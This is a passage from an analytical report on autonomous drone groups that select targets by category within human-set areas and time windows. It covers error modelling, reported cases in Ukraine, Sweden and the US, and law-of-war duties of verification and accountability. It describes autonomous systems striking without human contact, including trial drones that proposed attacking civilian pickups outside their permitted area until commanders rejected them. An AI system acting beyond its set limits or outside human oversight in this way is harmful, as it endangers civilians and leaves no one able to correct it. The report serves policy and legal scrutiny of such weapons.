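Halving the area halves the expected number of errors. Cutting the time by two-thirds lowers it by less than a fifth, because most of the look-alikes were already in the box when the drones arrived. A very short window might also leave part of the box unsearched, which would reduce both the errors and the number of launchers found. The density of look-alikes has the largest effect, and it is the figure a commander is least likely to know. The software would have to make about one-eighteenth as many errors to bring the expected number in the crowded box back down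 to 0.55.

The effect of the cap depends on how many real targets there are. Suppose the box contains six launchers and the software recognises all of them. In the quiet version, the drones find between six and seven matches on average, and the total exceeds the cap of eight in only about 2 per cent of missions. In the crowded version, they find about sixteen matches, ten of them false. If they attack in no particular order, about five of the eight strikes hit the wrong vehicle and three hit launchers.

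Without a cap, the twelve weapons would have hit seven or eight wrong vehicles and four or five launchers. The cap cuts both numbers by a third because it limits the number of strikes regardless of what they hit. The share of wrong strikes is about 63 per cent with or without the cap.

### Drones that make the same mistake

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent. Drones in one group are likely to run the same recognition software, trained on the same images, so if one drone mistakes a crop sprayer for a launcher, the others probably will too.

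Whether drones make the same mistakes matters a great deal if the designers rely on them to check each other. Suppose a second drone has to confirm every match in the quiet box. If its errors are independent of the first drone's, the expected number of false matches falls from 0.55 to less than 0.003. If it repeats the first drone's mistake eight times in ten, the number falls only to 0.44. Adding a different type of sensor, or software trained on different data, would probably help more than another identical drone.

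Errors with a shared cause also tend to occur in the same missions. In an extreme case, the software makes no mistakes in 199 districts out of 200, but in the last one it mistakes every look-alike for a launcher because of a common local model of lorry. The average is still 0.55 false matches per mission. Wrong strikes now happen in only one mission out of 200, but in that mission 110 vehicles match the description and the group is likely to use every strike it has. The cap is more useful here than in the crowded box, because without it the wrong strikes would continue until the weapons ran out. A pause after the first two strikes, so that a person could check the results, might be better still, but it would need a communications link.

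The calculation also assumes that the drones examine each object only once. If they examine each one five times, and changes in angle or light give the software a new chance of error each time, the expected number rises from 0.55 to about 2.7. The time limit then reduces the risk by more than the table shows. If the software always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, extra looks make no difference. In either case, a value of p measured on a test range may be wrong where there is smoke, camouflage or decoys.

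The formula covers only mistaken identity. Ireland's point about assessments going out of date also applies to correctly recognised launchers. That is a better reason to keep the time window short than the arrival of a few more lorries.

### The SIPRI and ICRC framework

Limits on area, time and number are only part of what Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, consider necessary. Their report was a joint project of the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It drew on a workshop in 2019 that worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. They divide the available controls into three groups:

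- Controls on the weapon's parameters include the type of target, the area, the duration, the effects of the weapon, and fail-safes that deactivate it outside its limits.
- Controls on the environment include warnings, barriers and exclusion zones that keep civilians away.
- Controls through human–machine interaction allow people to supervise the weapon and intervene.

In the invented mission, the commander sets the area, the time and the cap directly. A narrower description of the target reduces the number of look-alikes. Keeping civilian vehicles out of the box reduces that number further, and also reduces how many enter later. A supervisor can reject a false match before the drone strikes.

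Boulanin and colleagues expect that most missions will need all three. They consider limits of area and time critically important for a mobile weapon, but warn that these may not be enough on their own. They accept that weapons used against objects may not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, where the other controls make the user certain enough that protected people and objects are not at risk. Even the quiet box, with its 42 per cent chance of a false match, doesn't obviously qualify, though an empty stretch of sea might.

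Their general test is whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. This is hard to meet when a drone group is given a category of target, because the commander knows the area and the time exactly but may have only a rough idea of how many tractors and lorries are in the box.

Supervision is also the control that an enemy can most easily remove. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming and, where jamming is likely, to rely more on target restrictions and fail-safes. Supervision also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Murphy and Burke in which the number of people needed is the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. Twelve drones with one payload each would therefore need 25 people. Better automation may have lowered that number since, but people tend to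 stop watching a system closely once it seems reliable.

### Weapons that fly further and longer

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) collected public information on 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten countries. They concluded that the weapons' increasing range and flight time appear to have made it less predictable where, when and against whom armed forces use force. They recommend limiting the area and duration of such missions. They also doubt that one person can supervise many weapons at once, although the Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions.

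One example is the Israeli Harpy, which its manufacturer says can fly for nine hours. The operator chooses the area, and the Harpy searches it for radar signals in set frequency bands. It can attack a radar without direct supervision. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume its search. The operator has decided to destroy enemy radars in that area but does not know which one the weapon will hit, or when.

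This conclusion about unpredictability is a judgement, not a measurement. Bode and Watts could not establish from public sources which modes armed forces use in combat, and they caution that manufacturers may exaggerate how autonomous their products are. Endurance is only one part of the risk. In the invented mission, nine hours in the air produces four times as many false matches as 45 minutes, but few civilian objects give off signals like those of an air-defence radar, so a Harpy may encounter few look-alikes. A short-range drone that hunts for vehicles in a town could make more mistakes in ten minutes. Even if a weapon never misidentified a radar, its operator would not know who might be standing next to the radar when the weapon struck. Limits of area and time directly reduce that uncertainty, which the formula leaves out.

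Moving a drone within the box does not raise the expected number of false matches, because the formula already assumes that the group examines everything inside, but adding a target category can raise it a great deal. If the group could switch in mid-mission from air-defence launchers to military lorries, the number of look-alikes might go from 2 to 50 per km². That would raise the expected number of false matches from 0.55 to about 10, even if every drone stayed inside the fence, within its time window and under the cap.

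## What happened when drones chose targets inside an area set by humans?

A few reports now describe, though not in exact detail, real missions in which drones selected their own targets inside an area chosen by people. Two were attacks in Ukraine and one was a trial in Sweden. By contrast, in an American demonstration, an operator chose the target and the drones only carried out the attack.

Only the American demonstration clearly involved a drone group. The Swedish drone flew alone. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew near several others but apparently could not communicate with them. Ten drones took part near Bakhmut, but it is unclear whether they exchanged information.

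| Case | Who set the area | Who or what chose the target | Link to people during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | The Ukrainian team that launched the drones | Software | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Russian operators, who chose a petrol station | Probably software, on the final approach | None |
| Karlskoga, Sweden, January 2026 | The people running the trial, on a map | Software, by ranking the vehicles it detected | A standby pilot stayed connected |
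| Maryland, reported in August 2026 | No area limit reported | The operator, who marked five points on one tank | Camera picture until the attack began, then unclear |

### The test near Bakhmut

Nearly everything the public knows about this test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now runs a drone company. He described it to the magazine New Scientist in June 2026, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024.

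In his account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line and switched to an onboard mode called "Terminator". From then on nobody could steer them, watch their video or call off an attack. Software searched for targets and attacked what it found. Pilots later sent ordinary drones to inspect the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

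Kokhanovskyy described the area limit in a single phrase, saying that everything found "in this particular area will be dead", according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Smith calls the area geofenced in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, but nobody has published its size, how long the drones could search or what would have kept them inside. The software may have enforced a boundary, or the team may have just aimed the drones at a stretch of front and relied on short battery life to stop them wandering far.

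According to Smith, people decided only that the drones could attack anything the software identified inside the box, not whether to attack a particular soldier or truck. This is close to the widest form of approval, which covers anything detected in an area. Smith thinks it is easier to justify on a depopulated stretch of front than in a city, which is probably right as far as civilians go. But a boundary does not protect medics working at the front, or soldiers there who are wounded or surrendering. Ukrainian troops might also have been nearby, and none of these accounts mentions any coordination to keep them out of the area.

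None of them mentions a strike outside the area either. This is weak evidence that the limit worked, because the drones sent back no video and the pilots who checked afterwards inspected only the target area. The limit did not protect any soldier or vehicle inside the area.

Several writers call the ten drones a swarm. Going by Kokhanovskyy's remarks, the drones had no link to people, but it is unclear whether they communicated with each other. If they did not, two of them could have attacked the same truck, and the team could not have enforced a shared cap on strikes.

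The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, which would break the country's current rules. Tom's Hardware describes those rules as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal reports in a separate article that he wants Ukraine to change the rules, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. Still, the reported result for ten drones was only a couple of soldiers and a truck, which makes it seem less likely that the test was invented.

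His company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in control. That is possible, but the ban alone could explain why the company stopped.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of the evidence, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds an account of the drone's final approach.

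Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. The drone carried images of the terrain, which it could use to stay on course even if satellite navigation was jammed. Near the station, software would pick a final target of a kind it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded close to the station without reaching a target.

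The drone flew with about five others, although reports usually describe only one. None of them was transmitting, and the drones that investigators examined had no antennas for contact with an operator. Without radio, they could hardly have shared information or divided up the targets, so each probably operated independently.

The accounts do not mention a geofence. One drawn around the station and its neighbouring buildings would not have saved anyone, because the drone exploded near where the operators had sent it. An area limit can protect people outside the area, but these operators had sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, where anyone nearby was in danger whichever object the software picked.

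It is unclear whether the software's choice of target contributed to the deaths. A drone on a fixed course to known coordinates could have run into the same building. An operator watching the video might have steered around it, or turned away on seeing people, so the lack of a link to an operator may have mattered more than the automatic targeting.

Accounts also differ on how much the operators had decided. Meduza and The Insider report that the operators chose the station and left the final target to the software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. They "selected a target category, not a victim", writes Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who doubts that existing law can assign responsibility for such deaths. Schwarz and Dorsey, two academics writing in Asia Times, call the tanks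 only the probable target.

It is fair to say that the operators approved a category of target and not a particular victim, but that description leaves out the station. Approving the tanks at one known address is much narrower than approving any tank in the city. The drone would fit the Geneva description of a LAWS if the operators had given it only a list of object types and a destination, but it might not if they had identified those tanks themselves. Which they did is not clear from the published evidence.

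The strike is better documented than the Bakhmut test. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two of the drones, each containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The data on the computers was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they found the terrain images, as well as code showing which kinds of target the software had been trained to attack.

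However, the New York Times article did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, and the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. The missing antennas indicate that nobody was steering, but a drone without an antenna could also fly to fixed coordinates and explode there. The case for automatic targeting therefore depends on the computer and its code. Since the drone exploded before it reached a tank, nobody can tell from the impact what the software had selected, if anything.

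Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

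### The Swedish trial

The Swedish case took place on a test range at Karlskoga in January 2026. The software came from Scaleout Systems, a company founded by researchers from Uppsala University. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the drone detects vehicles with its camera, estimates where they are and scores each one. It then heads for the vehicle with the highest score. If it loses sight of that vehicle, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. If a higher-scoring vehicle comes into view, it can switch targets without asking an operator.

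Scaleout has not published the scoring formula, though people can set the criteria for each mission. In an invented example, staff value a radar vehicle at 10 and an engineering vehicle at 7, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence in the identification. A radar vehicle recognised with 60 per cent confidence scores 6, and an engineering vehicle at 95 per cent scores 6.65, so the drone heads for the engineering vehicle. If a clearer view then raises the confidence in the radar vehicle to 75 per cent, its score rises to 7.5 and the drone changes course. The order of attack in this example depends on the light and the camera angle as well as the values people set.

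InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, describes a trial in which the software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable object and the drone dropped explosives on it. Someone pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but did not take over.

The area limit was a map drawn by people (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Scaleout's own account does not describe an area limit, and the other reports do not give the map's boundaries. To test such a limit, the organisers would have needed to place a high-scoring vehicle just outside the area and see whether the drone ignored it, but nobody reports that they did. The test range was probably a more important safeguard than the map, since the organisers controlled who and what was on the range.

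Even with a perfectly reliable map, the software could still have chosen any vehicle inside the area. The trial showed that one drone could make and revise this choice after launch. Scaleout describes coordination among several drones as the next step.

The accounts of the trial do not quite match. Scaleout calls the aircraft the Airolit S1 and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the target types. InternetUA calls it ALMA, from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and says the target was an engineering vehicle. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) describes ALMA as a one-way attack drone, which would normally dive into its target instead of dropping a bomb. The accounts may describe different flights from the same event.

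There are other reasons for caution. Scaleout's account opens with a drone "deep in the Swedish arctic" with no network connection, but Karlskoga is in south-central Sweden, and InternetUA reports a continuous connection. InternetUA also says that BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event. The performance figures, including a claim that the software located targets to within one or two metres, come from a company with a commercial interest in the results.

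### Five drones and one tank

Auterion, a drone software company, gave its demonstration on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's August article, describes the sequence. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. A British Cold War tank stood at the other end of a maize field. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, marked five points on the tank, then lifted a red safety cover and pressed a button. Each drone locked onto its own point. They flew the last 200 metres without further control and hit the side of the tank one after another. The drones carried chalk charges instead of explosives.

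The operator had chosen the specific tank moments before the attack. The software had to keep each drone aimed at its part of the tank, even if the tank moved, but nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it could switch to a more valuable target. An area limit would have made little difference here. It might have helped if a drone had lost its lock and picked up another vehicle, but Bloomberg does not report that any did.

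It is less clear how much control the operator had after pressing the button. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg compares the drones at that point to unstoppable missiles, which suggests that the operator could not call them back. Even so, there was little time for the situation to change.

This is the best documented of the four cases because a journalist watched it, although Auterion chose the target and the setting. The company had also carried out a test with live warheads in January, at Camp Blanding in Florida. Auterion (2026) reports that one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets. InternetUA reports that the targets were inflatable tanks. Auterion states that American service members observed the test, but Defense and Munitions reports that they conducted it, so it is less clear who was flying.

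Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently checks every target found by AI before a drone may strike it, but that the technology could already do the whole job without people. By his count, drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which software helped to identify the target. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment. The drones attack individually, so even if the figure is right, we can infer little from it about how a group would behave.

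### Civilian pickups outside the area

The most direct evidence about an area limit comes from another American trial in the same Bloomberg article. The trial was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous drone groups, in which Auterion is one of 27 participants. In a round of tests in June 2026, the drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the designated operating area. The human commanders rejected the proposals.

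A defence official, who did not name the companies responsible, thought the drones had reverted to earlier training in which they learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. When drones share an error like this, one is unlikely to catch another's mistake.

The Pentagon describes people in these trials as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". "On the loop" often means that a supervisor can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. The official described a stricter arrangement, in which software can find and attack a target but a commander confirms the choice. If the link fails, a drone that needs confirmation has to hold fire, while one that only allows for a veto can carry on with the attack.

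The proposals contained an identity error and a location error. Software should have caught the location error easily, and the official did not explain why it hadn't. The companies may have left that check to the commanders, or the drones may have misjudged where the pickups were.

A working fence on weapon release would have ruled out these pickups as targets. If one had been parked a little further over, inside the operating area, only the commander could have prevented the strike. On a mission like the one near Bakhmut, where nobody could see what the drones had found, the attack would have gone ahead.

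## Can a commander verify targets before launch, as the law of war requires?

In the American trial, commanders reviewed the drones' proposed targets and rejected the white pickups. The law of war requires someone to make this kind of check before an attack. Lawyers disagree about who makes it, and when, if a commander approves only a category of target and the drones then fly out of contact.

### The duties in Article 57

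The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, regard the article as a statement of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out what this involves:

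- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit.
- They must judge proportionality by comparing the civilian harm they expect with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If the harm would be excessive, they may not attack.
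- Once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must call off or suspend the attack if they feasibly can.
- If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Sari recounts that the diplomats who negotiated the treaty rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to ensure that every target was military. An attacker who makes every feasible effort to verify a target and still hits a tractor has therefore not broken the verification rule.

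Governments differ on how sure an attacker must be. Under Norway's military manual, the target must be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain call for "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. A commander cannot meet any of these standards just by setting a strict threshold in the software, because the share of correct matches also depends on what else is in the box. In the invented mission with six launchers, about 92 per cent of the software's matches would be real launchers in the quiet box, but only about 37 per cent would be in the crowded box, which is too low even for Norway's standard.

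### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that verification looks like a single act but consists of four:

1. Information gathering means collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Reliability assessment means judging how far to trust that evidence.
3. Legal characterisation means deciding whether something of this kind is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully attack.
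4. Individuation means confirming that the object about to come under attack is the one to which all this work relates.

If people have picked out one launcher, they can complete all four steps before they send a weapon. If they have approved only the category "launcher", they can complete the legal characterisation, prepare the description that the software will match, and decide how close a match must be, but they cannot pick out an individual target because there is no specific object yet. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari observes that classing rocket launchers as military objectives does not establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

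He bases this partly on the wording of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and partly on how courts have treated attacks on areas. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as a defence. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. By the same reasoning, the military character of a kill box does not settle the status of a vehicle inside it, however carefully staff choose the box.

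Verification also has to stay current. Sari cites the British manual, which requires staff to review target lists constantly, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals, under which putting something on an approved list does not fulfill the duty to verify it. He concludes that a commander who delegates the choice of target cannot completely fulfill this duty at activation, after which the weapon can select and attack without a person. The duty lasts until the actual object has been identified, and with such a weapon the machine has to identify it.

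Sari does not call for a ban, although a few scholars have used similar reasoning to argue for one. Article 57 places its duties on people, but he finds nothing in it that stops them from using a machine to carry out part of the work. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires them to take part, other things being equal. If their involvement would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, he would allow the machine to do all four parts, provided that it can verify targets to the required level of certainty and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The first condition excludes the crowded box under any of the national standards above. The second leaves a good deal to the judgement of an officer who wants to attack quickly.

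### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari tests his argument on two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons. The first is based on the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael that can recognise types of target through its camera. In normal use, the operator assigns a particular target to each bomb. The customer's rules determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, and Rafael has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. Sari assumes a wider task for his second configuration, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch.

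| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 with the wider task |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile a library of radar signals, and the weapon listens for them | People prepare the target descriptions, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | People set the confidence level, and the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the confidence level, and the weapon compares what it sees with features it has learned |
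| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that active hostile radars are military objectives | People decide this before launch for each type of vehicle |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one radar and dives | The weapon ranks the vehicles, picks one, tracks it and confirms the match before it strikes |

The Harpy has a fairly simple identification task because the signal that reveals a hostile radar also places it in the target category. The Harpy also attacks as soon as it finds a match, so its identification has no time to go out of date. The SPICE-250 must rely on visual features, such as a launcher's outline, as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and other vehicles may share those features. It must also track the right vehicle from detection to impact. Sari thinks that if the software could change its own target descriptions or confidence levels as it learned,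 it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a human's legal decision or making a new one.

A drone group sent against air-defence vehicles is much closer to the second configuration, but one drone may identify a launcher and hand it over to another to strike. The second drone then has to pick out the same vehicle. If two similar vehicles are parked side by side, it might attack the wrong one even though the first drone identified the launcher correctly.

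Other legal duties also have to wait until the target is known. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it, or choose the least dangerous of several targets before finding them. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack and requires a communications link. It could make the assessment itself, although he finds near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This last option is the least demanding technically, but a weapon that broke off for every parked car would be of little use in a town. It would also have to recognise civilian objects reliably, and they vary far more than launchers do.

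### Judging the system and its setting

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, had already given a different answer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He was replying to critics such as Human Rights Watch, which had called in November 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, saying they could not meet legal standards. Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lawyer, developed the reply in *Out of the Loop*. At the time, they could still describe such weapons as not yet off the drawing board.

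Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people will keep making the proportionality decision for the immediate future. They make it when they program a system, launch it into a particular environment, or revise its criteria remotely. A commander has to consider what the system can do and where it will be used. Approving an imprecise weapon for use in a city would break the proportionality rule if excessive harm to civilians was reasonably likely. The same reasoning extends to verification, since a commander who knows how well the software recognises launchers, and what else is in the kill box, can judge before launch whether its matches will be good enough.

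They also explain how a commander could put such a judgement into software. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm from a weapon's precision and blast, the type of buildings and how many people are likely to be inside, and a machine could do these calculations. Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on context. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. So a commander could set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths for each type of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a ceiling of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If even one death would be too many, the commander should not use a weapon with a fixed ceiling of one. A more advanced system might raise the ceiling for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it depending on whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front.

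They hold machines and soldiers to the same standard, reasonableness. In a more recent defence of autonomous weapons, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. On this view, sending drones after a category of target is not wrong in principle, and each use should be judged by whether the commander should have sent those drones into that box.

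This approach differs from Sari's when circumstances change after launch. Suppose a launcher's crew parks beside a clinic an hour after the drones take off. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, the launch was lawful if a reasonable commander would have expected few civilians near launchers in that area. Sari would ask what on board the drone can detect clinics. A preset ceiling on deaths helps only if the drone can estimate how many people are in the clinic. Schmitt and Thurnher seem to describe the commander's decision more accurately, but Sari's reading is closer to the wording of the verification duty, which concerns what the weapon hits.

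The ICRC also wants people to make the legal judgement before activation, but sets a much stricter test. It holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines can carry out technical tasks. A commander must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Sending a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. Even the quiet box would probably fail this test. Schmitt and Thurnher's test might allow it, depending on how many people were likely to be in or near the wrong vehicles and how much the launchers mattered.

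The ICRC worries that complex drone swarms may behave in ways that nobody designed, so that a commander could predict their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that such swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful in all circumstances. That conclusion seems too broad for a group that only reassigns drones among a short list of named bridges, but it is more persuasive for one that chooses its own targets from a category.

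The duty to cancel or suspend an attack poses a difficulty for every version of the argument, because it applies when a problem "becomes apparent". If the drones send nothing back, as in the test near Bakhmut, the problem may never become apparent to anyone who could stop them. The ICRC answers that a commander may not escape the duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to fulfil. If it was feasible to use another weapon that would have allowed a person to intervene, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it. But the commander may reply that jamming made every weapon with a communications link useless, so the alternative was not feasible.

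### What counts as one attack

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify when an attack begins or how much it includes. If a drone group makes eight strikes in a kill box over several hours, they could count as eight attacks or one.

The choice determines how much a single approval covers. If the whole box is one attack, the commander makes one assessment before launch, weighing the total expected civilian harm against the value of destroying all the launchers. A strike beside a clinic that would be unlawful on its own might then be approved because only the totals are compared. If each strike is a separate attack, each needs its own verification and proportionality judgement, and there may be nobody in contact with the drones to carry these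 out. Sari cites the scholar Jonathan Kwik, who traces much of the dispute over autonomous weapons to this question and finds that the narrowest reading, in which every firing is an attack, would essentially rule them out.

The ICRC takes a position in between. It counts each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, but holds that each attack begins when a human activates the system. On this view, eight strikes are eight attacks, and the commander has to assess all of them in advance. The ICRC compares this to landmines, because a 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

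Sari objects that this is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own insistence that attackers gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If the attack starts at activation, it includes the search for a target, when the machine may be the only thing gathering information. The ICRC can partly answer this objection because it wants weapons that let people monitor the situation and intervene, but that answer doesn't work for a drone group with no link to its operators. For such a group, the ICRC relies on a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, which limits the damage but doesn't verify targets.

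Several countries, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that when attackers assess proportionality, they should judge the military advantage of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts that concerted strikes can count together if they share an objective, such as disabling an air-defence system made up of many radars. But the whole must be a "finite event with defined limits". Eight strikes on the launchers of one air-defence network could qualify. If the same drones then hit a passing fuel lorry unrelated to the network, that strike would need its own justification, because sharing a kill box is not enough to make strikes one attack.

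In *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, a law institute, Brehm (2017) argues that people must limit each individual attack in space and time and exercise "active and constant" control over it, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. These limits are meant to let people notice changing circumstances and adjust the operation in time. A geofence that kept drones inside a district for six hours would not achieve this if nobody could tell what was happening there. A ten-minute attack on a small area might, because the commander could reassess before sending the next group. Brehm's key messages set no maximum size or duration, so a commander would still have to judge how quickly a particular place was likely to change.

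Brehm is stricter still about force outside the conduct of hostilities, such as policing during an occupation. In those cases, human rights law generally requires a decision about the individual. She wants a person actively engaged in every use of force, which almost rules out approving targets by category.

### Who is responsible for an unintended victim?

Drones could stay within all their limits and still destroy a farmer's lorry because it looks like a launcher. One view is that the people who planned and approved the attack would be responsible, as with any other weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher write that those who launch or program the system "remain fully responsible" for complying with the rule of proportionality. The ICRC agrees that people remain accountable for deciding whether an attack is lawful, although it leaves aside the practical difficulty of holding them to account. Sari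 cites a paragraph in the June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks under which responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

The other answer is that responsibility gets lost. Brehm opens her study with the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's remark that if the lethal decision is purely automatic, the only person directly identifiable as the cause of death would be the victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raised the same problem after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

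Both answers can be right, because they are partly about different things. It is usually possible to find out who approved the category, the box and the time window. It is harder to show that this person broke the law, because the law judges the decision by what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably kills fifteen. The strike does not breach proportionality if five deaths would not have been excessive. The farmer's family may therefore learn who sent the drones and that nobody committed an offence. That can also happen after an ordinary air strike, but approving a category of target makes it more likely, because the commander never had to form a belief about this particular lorry.

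Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, may not fill the gap. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes it as a model for defining meaningful human control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines its elements, which are a relationship between superior and subordinate, whether the commander knew or should have known, a duty to prevent or repress, and causality. The doctrine fits drones awkwardly, because a drone can't commit a crime the way a soldier can and a commander can't punish it. It seems simpler to treat the drones as a weapon and ask whether the commander used them lawfully.

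Under the British manual, as Sari reports it, responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. It applies to anyone who has discretion in how the attack is carried out. In a drone group, software may make many of the choices that pilots would once have made. That leaves fewer people to share the responsibility and puts more of it on those who set the limits and the confidence level.

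The case against those people is strongest when the error was foreseeable. A commander who knew that the box was full of similar lorries, or who never tried to find out, would have little excuse. If staff had searched the area an hour earlier and found it almost empty, the same strike might be a lawful mistake. An investigator would have trouble proving anything without written records of the estimate of look-alikes, the software's test results and the reasons for the size of the box.

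## What limits do US policy and the Geneva talks demand?

The law of war sets no maximum size for a kill box or maximum length for a mission. The closest things to written rules are Directive 3000.09, which governs how the US armed forces design, approve and use autonomous weapons, and a text from the Geneva talks, which lists limits that governments have agreed on but do not have to follow.

### How the American directive classifies weapons

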